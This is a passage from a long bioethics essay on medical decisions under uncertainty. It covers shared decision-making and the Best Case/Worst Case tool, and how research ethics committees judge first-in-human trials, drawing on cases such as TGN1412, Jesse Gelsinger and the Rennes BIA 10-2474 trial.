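2. Describe each option as a course of events, including comfort care or no treatment. *Surviving or Thriving?*, an article on high-risk heart surgery, points out that risk calculators often miss what happens to quality of life after the first weeks, and that many patients expect to go straight home.
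3. Ask what the patient hopes for, what she could not accept, and how she feels about unknown odds. One way to ask about the odds is "Would you rather have the treatment we know well, even if the other might turn out much better?"
4. Recommend an option, and explain which of her answers led to it.
5. Agree on a plan and on what would change it.
6. Write down the plan, her reasons, and what nobody knew at the time. The next doctor will need this, and so will anyone who later judges the choice in hindsight.

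Doctors often don't discuss the patient's role in a decision. KevinMD's *The questions surgeons need to ask their seniors before surgery* (2019) describes two studies by Clarence Braddock, a professor of medicine at UCLA. In one, which used focus groups, 97% of older adults said they preferred a doctor who offered choices and asked their opinion. In the other, orthopaedic surgeons discussed the patient's role in the decision only 15% of the time, and checked whether the patient understood what surgery would involve 12% of the time.

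In intensive care, clinicians may have no chance to ask patients what they want. The clinical ethicist Sederstrom (2026), in *Ethically Sound Care Starts Before the ICU*, notes that care often begins in an emergency and that families frequently do not know the patient's wishes. Sederstrom would like these wishes to be discussed within 12 hours of admission, but would prefer that patients and families arrive already knowing them.

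### Informing, sharing and negotiating

When a doctor informs a patient, she explains a plan for him to accept or a set of options for him to choose from. In shared decision-making, the two exchange information, including what matters to the patient, and choose together. In negotiation, either side may also change the options. Some definitions of shared decision-making include negotiation.

Real consultations mix the three. *Patient participation in palliative care decisions* (Bélanger, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2016) followed 18 patients with advanced cancer through 101 consultations during a year with the palliative care service of a Montreal hospital. One patient, told that a urinary catheter had to go back in, complained of never having a choice. The doctor replied that there was always a choice, but explained that a bladder that could not empty might damage the kidneys, and offered a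 catheter with a bag or repeated catheterisation. The patient chose the bag. This was mostly informing, because the only open question was how to drain the bladder.

Another patient had spells of staring without responding. Her doctor suspected epilepsy and wanted her to see a neurologist, but she refused to stay in hospital another week to do so. The doctor agreed to look for an option that would not lengthen her stay, and they negotiated a plan that neither had proposed at the start.

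Negotiation is especially useful under deep uncertainty because it can produce an option better than any on the original list, such as a time-limited trial. But a compromise can be worse than both original plans. Half a course of chemotherapy, for example, might cause most of the side effects and do little to the tumour. The doctor should therefore treat a compromise as a new option and ask how it would turn out in each state of the world. She should also remember that the patient is ill and that she controls most of what is on offer, so he may give up things he would have argued about if he were well.

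### The Best Case/Worst Case tool

Best Case/Worst Case is a method for the second and third steps of the conversation. The surgeon Margaret Schwarze and her colleagues at the University of Wisconsin developed it for patients facing serious surgical illness. Its essential elements are spoken stories about possible futures and a handwritten drawing that shows the choice between treatments (Schwarze, Zelenski and colleagues, 2020, *Best Case/Worst Case*).

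The doctor draws a vertical line for each option. A star at the top of the line marks the best case, a box at the bottom marks the worst, and an oval between them marks the most likely course. She tells a short story about each case and writes a few words beside its mark. A long line means the option could turn out very differently from one patient to the next. She then asks the patient what he thinks of these possible outcomes and makes a recommendation.

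*Best Case/Worst Case-ICU* (Stalter, Hanlon and colleagues, 2024) explains why the method uses stories. Doctors usually present risks one organ at a time, such as a 50% chance of kidney failure, and such a figure does not describe a long recovery or life in a nursing home. The American College of Surgeons' *Best case worst case framework for communicating bad news* adds that probabilities can give false hope to patients intent on beating the odds. The method is also useful when nobody knows the probabilities, because doctors need only the bounds of what could happen to draw the star (the best case) and the box (the worst case).

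Suppose a man of 81 has failing kidneys and a weak heart. He can start haemodialysis, in which a machine cleans his blood three times a week, or have care without dialysis, in which doctors treat his symptoms as his kidneys fail. Nobody has good figures for people with his combination of illnesses. His doctor might tell these stories (the times are only illustrative):

| | Dialysis | Care without dialysis |
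|---|---|---|
| Best case (star) | He lives three more years, worn out on dialysis days and much as he is now on the others | He lives 18 months at home, slowing down, with few bad days until the end |
| Most likely (oval) | He lives about a year, with several hospital stays, and comes to need help with washing and dressing | He lives six to nine months, mostly at home, and sleeps more and more |
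| Worst case (box) | His blood pressure collapses during the sessions; he goes into hospital and dies there two months later | Fluid fills his lungs and he dies within weeks, struggling for breath |

The patient says that he spent eight weeks in hospital last winter and will not do that again, and that his brother is coming from Canada in four months and he badly wants to see him. The doctor recommends starting dialysis, which she thinks gives him the better chance of seeing his brother, and stopping if it puts him in hospital for more than a week. He dislikes losing three days a week to dialysis. She agrees to two sessions a week while his kidneys still produce some urine, but refuses to go down to one because she expects that fluid would then build up dangerously. They agree to review the plan in six weeks.

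The stopping rule removes the long stay in hospital before death from the worst-case story about dialysis, which shortens the line from the bottom. The drawing makes such improvements easier to find because both of them can point to the part of the line that he fears.

The oval is the weakest part of the method under deep uncertainty. To place it, the doctor has to judge which outcome is most probable, and nobody may know that. A kidney specialist who has treated many frail men can reasonably draw one. KJ's doctors could have told his parents a best and a worst story about the gene editor, but they should have left out the oval because they had no basis for placing it.

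The height of the marks on the page is also a problem, because a doctor who puts one outcome above another is ranking them, perhaps without noticing. She might draw two years in a nursing home well above death at home within weeks, while the patient would put them the other way round. She can avoid this by asking him to place the marks himself, or at least to move them. The line also looks the same whether the worst case happens to one patient in a hundred or to four in ten, so if the doctor has a usable figure, she should add it.

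### Studies of the tool

The early studies were small. In a 2017 pilot described in NEJM Journal Watch, Taylor and colleagues compared surgeons' conversations before and after training in the tool. The median score on a standard scale of shared decision-making rose from 41% to 74%. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the pilot was far too small for much valid numerical analysis, but the method could be useful to all physicians. The scoping review *Communicating health risk in chronic kidney disease* describes another encouraging pilot, by Zimmermann and colleagues, with older adults deciding about dialysis. Scores of this kind show that doctors can learn to talk differently, but they don't measure whether patients get treatment that suits them better.

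Schwarze's group later adapted the tool for trauma intensive care, where decisions about surgery are usually too urgent for a long conversation. Each day, the care team tells the stories about the treatment already under way and records them on a sheet in the patient's room. If the patient catches pneumonia, the team moves the star down and describes a worse best case. This version has only a best and a worst case, which suits a condition whose course nobody can yet predict.

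A randomised trial of the daily version, registered as NCT05780918, is under way in eight US trauma centres. It has a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital starts with usual care and switches to the tool at a randomly assigned time. Stalter and colleagues planned six periods of three months. In the first, all eight hospitals give usual care. In each of the next four, two more hospitals train their staff, and in the last, all eight use the tool. Because some hospitals switch before others, the researchers can separate the tool's effect from changes over time, which was not possible in the Los Angeles study of time-limited trials.

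UC Davis' *A Randomized Clinical Trial of Scenario Planning for Older Adults* covers patients aged 50 or over who spend at least three days in intensive care after a serious injury. The researchers expected to follow about 4,500 patients and survey 1,500 relatives and up to 1,600 clinicians. The main outcome is how relatives rate the quality of communication five to seven days after admission. The other outcomes are clinicians' moral distress and patients' length of stay in intensive care. The researchers do not survey patients or link relatives' answers to what happened to each patient, so even a clearly positive result would not show that patients received the care they wanted.

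Under the protocol, the trial was due to finish by the end of 2025. Tundra Space's *A Communication Tool to Improve Communication in the ICU*, a copy of the registry record, now gives an end date of 31 December 2026 and lists the trial as active but no longer recruiting. The trial's main results still appear to be pending.

The researchers estimate that the tool reached 1,354 of 1,849 eligible patients, or 73% (Fritz, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025, *Best Case/Worst Case Communication Tool for Trauma Intensive Care Units*). Average weekly use ranged from 45% at one hospital to 100% at another. Incomplete use could reduce the average effect measured in the trial. If the tool raised a relative's rating by one point whenever doctors used it, and had no effect otherwise, the average gain would be about 0.7 points overall and less than half a point at the hospital that used it least.

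Fritz and colleagues also interviewed 48 clinicians. Many said that families found it easier to accept bad news after watching the best case get worse over several days. Nurses valued having the senior doctor's forecast in writing, because after the doctor had left, relatives asked them what it meant. The tool took one or two minutes per patient, but one doctor skipped it on a day with 21 patients. Some clinicians misunderstood "best case" at first and wrote that the best case was for the family to choose comfort care. The trainers corrected this because it was a judgement about what the family ought to do.

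After 12 months, seven of the eight hospitals had stopped using the sheet, though four of those seven said their doctors still talked in terms of best and worst cases. The study has no direct evidence from families, and clinicians who like a tool may overestimate how much it helps other people, so the relatives' ratings in the main trial will be much better evidence.

### Prompting doctors to offer comfort care

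A simpler approach is to remind doctors to have the conversation. *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients* (Courtright, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts in the electronic records of 17 intensive care units at ten hospitals. The trial included 3,500 hospital stays by adults who had a serious chronic illness and had been on a ventilator for at least two days. One prompt asked doctors to record how well they expected the patient to function in six months. The other asked whether they had offered treatment focused on comfort and, if not, why not. The researchers compared each prompt, and the two together, with usual care.

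Neither prompt changed the main outcome, length of stay in hospital. Courtright and colleagues counted every death as a very long stay, so that earlier deaths could not make the prompts appear to succeed. Other ways of counting deaths gave similar results. There was also no detectable difference in deaths in hospital.

The prompt about comfort care may have had some effect. With it, doctors wrote comfort-care orders after 3.6 days, compared with 4.5 under usual care, and 10.9% of patients went from hospital to hospice care, compared with 7.3%. But these were two of 22 secondary measures, and the other 20 showed no effect. With 22 measures and the usual 5% error rate, about one false positive is likely by chance.

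The trial is good evidence that such prompts do not shorten hospital stays. It is weaker evidence about whether they improve decisions, because a patient who understands the odds and chooses to continue treatment has decided well and may stay just as long. Doctors completed the form for 75% of patients, but a completed form does not show what the doctors said or whether anyone asked the patient's family a question.

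### How people respond to unknown odds

Ellsberg's urn problem suggested that many people prefer known odds to unknown ones when money is at stake. Attema and colleagues tested whether people have the same preference when their health is at stake. They asked 65 students in Rotterdam to imagine a disease that left them 50 more years of life, provided they took a drug. The students chose between drugs that could lengthen or shorten those 50 years. In one part of the experiment they knew each drug's success rate, such as 50%, and in the other they knew only a range with the same midpoint, such as 30% to 70%. A series of choices narrowed down the point at which a student found two prospects equally good.

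Knowing the odds made little difference to the students when only gains were possible. When losses were possible, they were more pessimistic if the odds were vague, mainly when the loss was unlikely. They gave more weight to a "0 to 20%" chance of losing years of life than to a chance of exactly 10%. The Bayes factor was 45, meaning that a difference between the two weights made the data 45 times as probable as no difference did. The evidence for a difference was weaker at a 30% chance (a Bayes factor of about 4), and at 70% and 90% the evidence favoured no difference.

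The students were about 21 years old, their disease was imaginary, and their choices had no consequences for them. If patients are similar, however, hearing "we don't know how often it does harm" will put them off more than hearing "we don't know how often it works." Attema and colleagues conclude that reducing uncertainty about losses matters more than reducing it about gains. A team with time to investigate either the harms or the benefits, but not both, should probably choose the harms.

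Whether an outcome is a gain or a loss depends on what the patient expected. The researchers presented 50 years as the starting point, but patients have their own expectations. Two more years of life is a gain to someone who expected to die within the year and a loss to someone who expected to live ten more. The same vague range could therefore bother one patient much more than another, and a doctor's wording might have a similar effect.

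Experiments like this cannot show what happens when a doctor admits ignorance to a real patient. Bélanger and colleagues found that doing so invited patients to take part in the decision. One man with colon cancer also had an irregular heartbeat, which gave him about a 5% chance of a stroke each year. Blood thinners would lower that chance but could make him bleed. His doctor said several times that there was no clear answer. The man protested, "I can't give you the answers," but then described how active he still was. This mattered because his doctor thought clots were a greater danger for someone who moved less, and they agreed to keep him off blood thinners for the time being.

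Patients' preferences were more likely to conflict with their doctors' when the doctors did not mention uncertainty. But these cases may also have differed in other ways, since doctors have less reason to mention uncertainty when the evidence is clear. The study also covered only one palliative care team, which was unusually committed to patients' views. Fritz and colleagues report that some trauma clinicians feared that describing the worst case would frighten the families of patients who were doing well. They also cite research in which patients preferred optimistic doctors.

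Doctors have to tolerate uncertainty before they can discuss it. In *‘I was a bit hasty … I was a young resident!’*, Belhomme, Lescoat and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 trainee doctors in Rennes, France, about times when they had felt especially unsure. The trainees tried to reduce the uncertainty, protect themselves from its effects, or adapt to it. Early in training, some avoided it. One recalled not wanting to see a patient for fear of blame, and waiting for a senior doctor to go instead.

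Only one of the 14 trainees described deliberately asking whether more information could resolve the uncertainty. Most responded to the situation, especially its urgency. This was a small group of volunteers recalling past events, but their accounts suggest that trainees may not distinguish between kinds of uncertainty unless taught to. Those who don't will find it hard to tell a patient why something is unknown.

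### Whose caution should count

If a doctor dislikes unknown odds more than her patient does, the two may favour different treatments on the same evidence. The patient's attitude should normally take priority, as should his view of the outcomes, because he will bear the result. A doctor's caution may also protect the doctor. One trainee in Rennes described a patient whose doctors could not prove that her lymphoma had returned. A meeting of specialists approved treating her anyway, and the trainee said that deciding together gave each of them some relief and also had a legal side. It is sensible for doctors to share a hard decision with colleagues, but the relief they get from doing so does not benefit the patient.

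It is far from settled whether disliking unknown odds is a mistake, as the arguments over Ellsberg's urn showed. A Bayesian might say that it is, and that doctors should not base treatment on patients' mistakes. Either way, the doctor can check for plainer errors, since some patients may take "unknown" to mean "dangerous", or assume that a familiar treatment has known odds when it does not. If the patient understands the ranges and still prefers the narrower one, the doctor has no medical fact that would show him to be wrong.

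When surrogates decide for a patient, they should try to apply the patient's attitude to uncertainty instead of their own, but few people have told their families how they feel about vague probabilities. The patient's past choices may help. If a woman twice volunteered for trials of new drugs, that is some evidence of how she regards uncertainty, and her son should give it more weight than his own anxiety.

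### Recommending and handing over

A doctor's recommendation can steer a patient too much. When the evidence leaves the choice open, the advice must rest partly on somebody's values, and a doctor who has not asked about the patient's values will use her own. Patients may not resist the doctor's advice. In Montreal, a man who was worried that his doctor would reduce his pain medication ended by saying, "It's all right, you are the doctor."

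A doctor who withholds a recommendation still influences the patient through the order in which she presents the options and how vividly she describes each one, and this influence is harder for him to notice than open advice. It seems better to ask about his values, then recommend openly and give the reason: "You said you would not go back into hospital for weeks, so I would stop treatment if it required that." The doctor can ask herself whether different answers from the patient would have changed her advice. If not, she should tell him that the advice rests on her own view.

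Some patients ask the doctor to decide. Bélanger and colleagues describe a man with stomach cancer who had suffered a heart attack during chemotherapy. Surgeons had put in a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. Blood thinners would help keep it open but could make the cancer bleed, and his doctors disagreed about whether he should take them. He said he would prefer his physician to decide. The doctor told him it was his life and his decision.

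The patient was in no state to compare two ways of dying, and pressing him further could easily have meant abandoning him. But he had already said that he wanted to put the chances on his side. He then said, in tears, that if his heart failed again he wanted no more surgery or resuscitation. A relative took this to mean that he feared another blockage more than a bleed. The doctor proposed continuing the drug with weekly blood tests and stopping it if he bled, and the patient said he felt supported.

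The doctor could probably have offered that plan sooner. A patient who asks someone else to decide is making a choice, and a doctor can accept it without going back to her own values. She works out a plan from what he has said, tells him what it is, and gives him a chance to object. The Montreal physicians seem to have known this, since they warned trainees against pressing patients to decide alone. But when a patient tried to hand over the decision, they often repeated that the outcome was uncertain or that the choice was his.

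### What a clinician may refuse

Clinicians may decline to offer a treatment, and they often do so before involving the patient. *Moral reasoning during vascular surgeons’ case conferences* describes meetings held mainly to decide what surgery, if any, to offer a patient. The surgeons valued these meetings partly because they lacked robust evidence and every operation carried a risk of harm. Combining several surgeons' knowledge is a good way to estimate those harms, but there is a danger that the surgeons also decide how much risk is worth taking, which depends on the patient. They can reduce this danger by telling her which operations they ruled out and why.

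The ranges can help separate a medical limit from a difference in values. Suppose a patient wants an operation that would cause severe pain in nearly all cases and, even on the most hopeful credible assumptions, would leave him alive and conscious in at most 1%. A surgeon can reasonably decline, because it would cause great suffering for almost no chance of benefit. If the credible range is instead 1% to 40%, calling the operation futile would be misleading. The surgeon may think it unwise, but another informed person could accept the risk.

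She may still have good reasons to refuse in the second case, such as a lack of the necessary skill or a shortage of intensive-care beds. She should then give the real reason, offer a second opinion, and help arrange a transfer if another team is willing. Her discomfort with unknown odds is a weaker reason, because the patient would bear most of the harm. She can sometimes compromise by offering the treatment with a stopping rule, as the kidney doctor did. If they still cannot agree, the dispute may go to an ethics committee or a court.

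## How research ethics committees judge first-in-human trials

A research ethics committee reviewing a first-in-human trial has no results from earlier patients, and it must decide before the researchers recruit anyone. US federal rules require the committee, called an institutional review board (IRB), to find that the researchers have minimised the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits participants may get and the knowledge the trial should produce.

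A study of a drug that nobody needs should be rejected even if it minimises the risks, because it offers too little in return. A study of a valuable drug should also be rejected if a lower dose would answer the same question. Baugh, Bolcic‐Jankovic and colleagues (2025) point out in *Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials* that US agencies have given institutional review boards (IRBs) little guidance on how to weigh risks against benefits. Each board can therefore use its own method.

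### Why frequency times severity fails

In clinical research, people usually calculate a risk by multiplying a harm's frequency by its severity. Suppose a committee scores the severity of liver failure at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. If an established drug causes liver failure in 2% of patients, the risk score is 1.6, which the committee can compare with the drug's benefits or with another drug's risks.

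If nobody has taken the drug, a committee might be able to defend any frequency from 0.01% to 20%. The score could then be anything from 0.008 to 16, so the committee could justify almost any verdict by its choice of frequency. A harm that nobody has thought of gets no score, which has the same effect as a score of zero. Kimmelman's *Gene Transfer and the Ethics of First-in-Human Research* describes the uncertainty in small early trials as "unbounded".

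Results from the first few participants do not narrow the range of plausible risks much. As with the small X-SCID trials, even a fairly common harm may not appear among ten people.

A risk matrix for gene therapy and genome editing is one attempt to make the assessment more systematic. It lists nine mechanisms of harm, such as inserting a gene where it disrupts another one, and pairs each with an estimate of its probability in the World Health Organization's standard terms. Bittlinger, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk assessment in gene therapy and somatic genome-editing*, interviewed 15 experts about the matrix. They found a clear demand for a structured approach, and the interviews suggested that the nine categories could help people prepare for a new study. But they concluded that the matrix also needs information about the animal models, long-term risks and the patients.

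The matrix has a more basic limitation. Schnarr and Mertz note that some of the experts liked the idea but said it could reveal nothing about harms for which there is little or no evidence. A committee might also read an empty cell as a sign of safety when nobody has looked for the harm. The committee could reduce that risk by marking each cell "looked for and not found", "found" or "not studied", but a harm with an unknown mechanism would still have no cell.

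Committees therefore have to rely less on estimating the risk and more on limiting the harm if the drug turns out to be worse than expected. The protocol measures for this are fairly standard.

### Animal evidence and mechanism

The committee learns about the laboratory and animal work mainly from the investigator's brochure, a summary that the trial's sponsor writes. It should first ask whether the animals resemble humans in the ways that matter for the drug. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) tells sponsors to justify their choice of species, for example by comparing where the drug's target occurs in animals and humans and how strongly the drug binds to it in each. It also warns that the drug may affect animals and humans differently even when their targets are very similar.

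TGN1412, an antibody that made six volunteers critically ill in London in 2006, is the standard example of a drug whose main danger did not show up in animal studies. It activated immune cells through a receptor called CD28. Monkeys have a nearly identical receptor, and they tolerated large doses. Researchers later found that those monkeys lack the receptor on a type of memory cell that reacts violently to the antibody in humans, so they could not have the same reaction.

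A drug's mechanism is also a reason for more caution if its effects are long-lasting or irreversible, if a small increase in dose greatly increases the effect, or if no similar drug has ever been given to people. When a drug acts only on a human target, the agency accepts laboratory studies of human cells or of animals engineered to carry the target. It adds that the dangers of such a drug are harder to predict, though not necessarily greater.

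Even with good evidence of safety, a trial is not worthwhile if the drug has little chance of working. *Initial heritable genome editing* (Ranisch, Trettenbach and Arnason, 2022) cites a review of more than 700 animal and laboratory efficacy studies, taken from over 100 brochures that sponsors had sent to German university medical centres. Most of the studies had no sample-size calculation, random assignment or blinded assessment.

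Favourable results from animal studies are stronger evidence that a drug works when the studies were done carefully. In an invented example, 10 of every 100 candidate drugs would help patients. Careful studies give favourable results for 8 of those 10 and for 18 of the 90 useless drugs, so 8 of the 26 drugs that look promising (31%) work. If careless studies give favourable results for the same 8 but for 54 of the useless drugs, only 8 of 62 (13%) work. A committee will not know the real figures, but it can check which kind of study the sponsor ran. *Assessing risk/benefit for trials using preclinical evidence* (Kimmelman and Henderson, 2015) proposes a structured process for this, which draws on published guidelines for designing such studies. The process begins by gathering all the relevant studies, because a sponsor's brochure may leave out those with unfavourable results.

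### Who should go first

Researchers can give a new drug first to healthy volunteers or to patients. *Who should be included in first-in-human trials?* (van Kempen, de Vries and colleagues, 2025) lists 181 reasons for and against including various groups, collected from 80 publications. Healthy people are easier to recruit, and their results are easier to interpret because they have no illnesses and take no other medicines. But they have more to lose, they cannot benefit medically, and the drug may behave differently in patients. Payment may also tempt them to hide health problems.

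Whether to start with healthy volunteers or patients depends on the treatment, not on how many reasons favor each group. Healthy volunteers seem appropriate for a pill that leaves the body within a day and resembles drugs already in use, but it is hard to justify testing a permanent genetic change first in people who don't have the disease.

Choosing which patients to enroll can be just as difficult. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old American, had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, a disorder related to KJ's that impairs the removal of ammonia. He died in 1999, four days after researchers injected a virus carrying a working gene into his liver. The team had considered treating newborns with the fatal form of the disease, but an ethicist advised that their parents would be too desperate to consent freely. A stable adult could give better consent, but he had much more to lose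 than a dying infant.

### The starting dose and the first participant

Researchers traditionally base the first dose on the highest dose that caused no observable harm in animals, called the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL). They convert it to a human equivalent and divide by a safety factor. They can instead start from the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), which they estimate partly from studies of human cells.

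The first dose of TGN1412 was enough to occupy about 90% of the receptors on the volunteers' immune cells, though it must have looked very cautious at one five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys had tolerated. In the simplest model of binding, the share of receptors occupied is C/(C + K), where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration that occupies half of them. Occupying 90% takes a concentration of 9K and occupying 10% takes K/9, so a dose meant to occupy only 10% would have been about 81 times smaller.

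The European Medicines Agency now advises that healthy volunteers normally start below the dose expected to have a pharmacological effect. The more doubt there is about whether the animal results apply to humans, the stronger the case for basing the dose on the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL). Choosing a starting dose is harder for patients, because a dose too low to have any effect exposes them to risk and inconvenience with no chance of helping them. The agency accepts that a very low starting dose may be wrong for some patients, and allows different approaches for advanced cancer and other life-limiting diseases.

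The other problem in London was the short time between doses. Staff gave the antibody to the six men about ten minutes apart, and the first symptoms appeared about an hour later, when all six had received it. The agency now recommends sentinel dosing, in which researchers give the drug to one participant and watch for a reaction before giving it to the rest. If a share q of people would react badly, dosing six people at once harms 6q on average. Dosing one first, and the other five only if the first is well, harms q + 5q(1 − q) on average.

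| Share who would react badly | Average harmed, six at once | Average harmed, one first |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.75 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.55 |

Sentinel dosing therefore protects well against a reaction that affects nearly everyone, such as the reaction to TGN1412, but hardly at all against an uncommon one. It also works only if the reaction appears during the waiting period.

### Raising the dose and knowing when to stop

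The European Medicines Agency issued its first guideline on first-in-human trials in 2007. In January 2016, one volunteer died and five others were hospitalized during a trial in Rennes, France. RAPS's *EMA to Revise Phase I Trial Guidance, Draft Expected in Late 2016* (2016) reports that the French company Biotrial was running the trial for the Portuguese drug company Bial. According to Research Professional News' *Guidance for early clinical trials changed following death* (2017), investigators found shortcomings in how the trial was run but concluded that it complied with the existing rules.

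The drug, BIA 10-2474, blocks an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like substances. Earlier volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 mg and daily doses of up to 20 mg without serious harm. The next group took 50 mg a day. One man fell ill on the fifth day and went to hospital that evening. The next morning, staff gave the other five their sixth dose. Sentinel dosing with a wait of a day or two would not have revealed the danger, because the harm appeared only after repeated doses.

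A committee could still have questioned the plan to raise the dose. Much smaller doses already blocked nearly all of the enzyme, so a higher dose offered little further benefit and made the drug more likely to act on other targets. Later laboratory work found that the drug blocks several other enzymes in human nerve cells, though nobody has proved that this caused the injuries.

The agency's 2017 revision addresses these problems in several ways:

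- The protocol must set a maximum exposure for each part of the trial, taking into account the point at which the drug has fully blocked or activated its target.
- Researchers must review the results from one group before treating the next, including late reactions in earlier groups.
- In healthy volunteers, dosing stops if one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two people in the same group have severe but non-serious ones.
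- The sponsor must tell investigators and participants about an emerging safety problem before the next planned dose.

The stopping rule would have applied in Rennes on the first evening, as long as the doctors accepted that the drug might have caused the man's illness. The other five would have missed their sixth dose and had the chance to refuse further doses, but they had already taken five, so nobody can say how much harm this would have prevented.

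The European Medicines Agency's *Strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human and early clinical trials* still lists the 2017 revision as current. In the United States, the FDA has issued draft guidance on using mathematical models of the body to choose a first dose, mainly for drugs where the agency recommends the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL) approach. RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on early-phase IND studies for solid tumors* reports a separate draft on first trials of cancer drugs.

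The European guideline does not formally cover gene and cell therapies, although the agency says some of its principles may apply to them. This gap matters because several of the safeguards rely on a drug's effects wearing off, and researchers cannot undo an edit to a patient's cells by stopping treatment. For such a treatment, safety depends more on the evidence gathered before the first dose and on the wait before the second participant is treated.

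### What the consent form should say

*Is Malaysia Ready for Human Gene Editing* reports that nobody had told Gelsinger that earlier patients had suffered dangerous side effects or that three monkeys had died after similar injections. Both facts could have changed his decision. A committee should therefore check that the consent form includes every serious finding in animals or earlier participants that appears in the brochure.

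The consent form should also state what nobody knows about the drug's risks. "Serious side effects are not expected" suggests that someone has estimated the risk and found it low. A more accurate version might be: "You would be among the first people to receive this drug. We do not know how often it causes serious harm, and it may cause harms that we have not thought of."

Ranisch and colleagues distinguish two mistakes that a consent form can encourage. In therapeutic misconception, participants think the study's main purpose is to treat them. In therapeutic misestimation, they understand the purpose but overestimate their chance of benefit or underestimate the danger. Avoiding the word "therapy" may help prevent the misconception. Misestimation is harder to prevent in a first trial because there is no correct figure to give. At most, the form can state that the starting dose is probably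 too low to help, if that is the case.

A perfect consent form would not make a badly designed trial acceptable. A committee reviews the protocol before anyone signs because volunteers cannot be expected to notice flaws in it, such as the overly short gaps between doses in the London trial.

### What committee chairs say about their own reviews

Baugh and colleagues surveyed IRB chairs at American medical schools and research hospitals between November 2022 and April 2023, and 148 chairs, co-chairs or vice-chairs replied.

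| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Early-phase trials are harder to assess than later ones | 66% |
| Own board does an "excellent" or "very good" job of it | 91% |
| Own board is not "very prepared" to analyse the risks | 38% |
| Own board is not "very prepared" to analyse the value of the knowledge | 42% |
| Board relies to a great extent on the sponsor's brochure | 72.6% |
| Board relies to a great extent on its members' expertise | 63.4% |
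| Board relies to a great extent on outside experts | 8.2% |
| FDA clearance gives some assurance that risks and benefits are in balance | 91% |

Baugh and colleagues question how so many boards can do very good work without being very prepared. They suggest that chairs may have given flattering answers or relied too much on other bodies. These ratings conflict less than they seem to, because chairs could also answer "mostly prepared". No chair called their board unprepared, and the average preparedness score was 13.1 out of 15.

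More importantly, self-ratings cannot show whether boards make good decisions. A board that had approved a trial like the one in London would probably have rated itself highly until the volunteers fell ill. Few trials end in disaster, even badly reviewed ones, so most boards never have such a reason to lower their ratings. A better test would be to send the same protocols, some with planted flaws, to many boards and count how many flaws each one finds.

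In the survey, boards that had reviewed no early-phase trials in the past year averaged 11.4 for preparedness, compared with 13.6 for those that had reviewed ten or more. The higher score could reflect greater skill or just greater confidence. For early trials in neurology, 77% of chairs said a standardised process would be mostly or very helpful, and 67% said the same of an outside group that would analyse risks and benefits and advise the board.

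The reliance on brochures is worrying given the German findings about their quality, especially as only about half of the chairs thought that animal and laboratory studies gave them enough information. The trust in FDA clearance is also partly misplaced. Baugh and colleagues explain that the FDA assesses a trial's risks but has no mandate to weigh them against the knowledge to be gained. That is the IRB's job, and nobody does it if the board assumes that the FDA already has.

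US policy in 2026 has focused on speed. *Operation TrialBlazer*, a plan from the US health department (HHS), lists IRB approval among the steps that add time after the FDA's 30-day review. In September, the FDA (2026) announced the final design of a pilot programme for faster first trials. Under the plan described in July by Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026), academic centres and contract research companies would advise sponsors on their protocols and support IRB review at the same time, while the FDA would keep its power to halt a trial.

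Such advice might give boards the outside expertise that most rarely use. But an institution that helped write a protocol may find it hard to reject. Hogan Lovells' *FDA moves to accelerate US clinical development* reports that the FDA asked whether an institution acting as both IRB and adviser would need extra safeguards against conflicts of interest.

### What could justify the remaining risk

Once a committee is satisfied that the researchers have minimised the risks, it must decide whether the trial is worth the risks that remain. For a trial that compares two treatments, the usual standard is equipoise, which means that experts disagree about which treatment is better. No participant then gets care that the experts as a group consider inferior.

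Equipoise is poorly suited to first-in-human trials. A healthy volunteer has no disease to treat, and the first patients often get a dose chosen to have almost no effect. No expert would consider that dose as good as an effective standard treatment, so a strict requirement of equipoise would rule out many first trials. A trial could meet it only if patients have no effective alternative and the first dose has a realistic chance of helping them.

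Many cancer doctors take that view of their own trials. According to McGill University, a 2014 position paper by the American Society of Clinical Oncology declared that phase 1 studies, the earliest stage of human testing, offer a viable therapeutic option for patients with advanced cancer. Kimmelman challenged that position, and the society reaffirmed its policy in *Reaffirming and Clarifying the American Society of Clinical Oncology’s Policy Statement* (Weber, Levit and colleagues, 2016).

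Part of the disagreement comes from treating a decision by several people as if one person made it. A committee can approve a trial because it judges the knowledge worth the risk, without believing that the drug is a good treatment for anyone who enrols. The doctor who refers a patient has to decide whether joining is reasonable for that patient, given the alternatives. The patient may join to help others or in the hope of benefiting. A patient can therefore hope for a cure without contradicting a committee that gives the chance of one almost no weight.

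This approach justifies a first-in-human trial mainly by its social value. *The unique status of first-in-human studies* (2017) argues that because participants are not expected to benefit directly, committees need a more systematic way to assess that value, so that people do not take risks in futile trials. This seems the better standard because it applies equally to healthy volunteers and patients, and it stops a sponsor from using an unsupported hope of benefit to excuse a dangerous design.

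Judging a trial by its social value is difficult because that value is as uncertain as the risk. Most new drugs fail, and their developers are likely to overrate them. A committee can partly avoid predicting success by asking what researchers would learn if the drug failed. *Ethics of Early Clinical Trials of Bio-Artificial Organs* sets out Kimmelman's view that every treatment starts out as a poison, and that research finds the conditions under which it becomes useful. Researchers who measure whether the drug reached its target can find out whether it failed because of the dose or because the idea behind the drug was wrong. They may learn very little from a failure if they measure only whether patients improve.

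If knowledge can justify risk, a valuable enough trial may seem to justify any level of danger to its participants. One proposal is to set a fixed limit on the risk, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. This would protect participants from enthusiastic researchers and from their own poor judgement, and would protect medicine from the loss of trust that follows a death.

Some ethicists oppose any preset limit on the risk that adults who give informed consent may take in a trial. They point out that society lets people fight fires and donate kidneys to strangers, and they argue that a study that could end an epidemic might justify more risk than a study of a new hay fever pill. They are still wary of exposing participants to a substantial chance of serious harm, because any single study's benefit to society is so uncertain and the drug may never reach patients.

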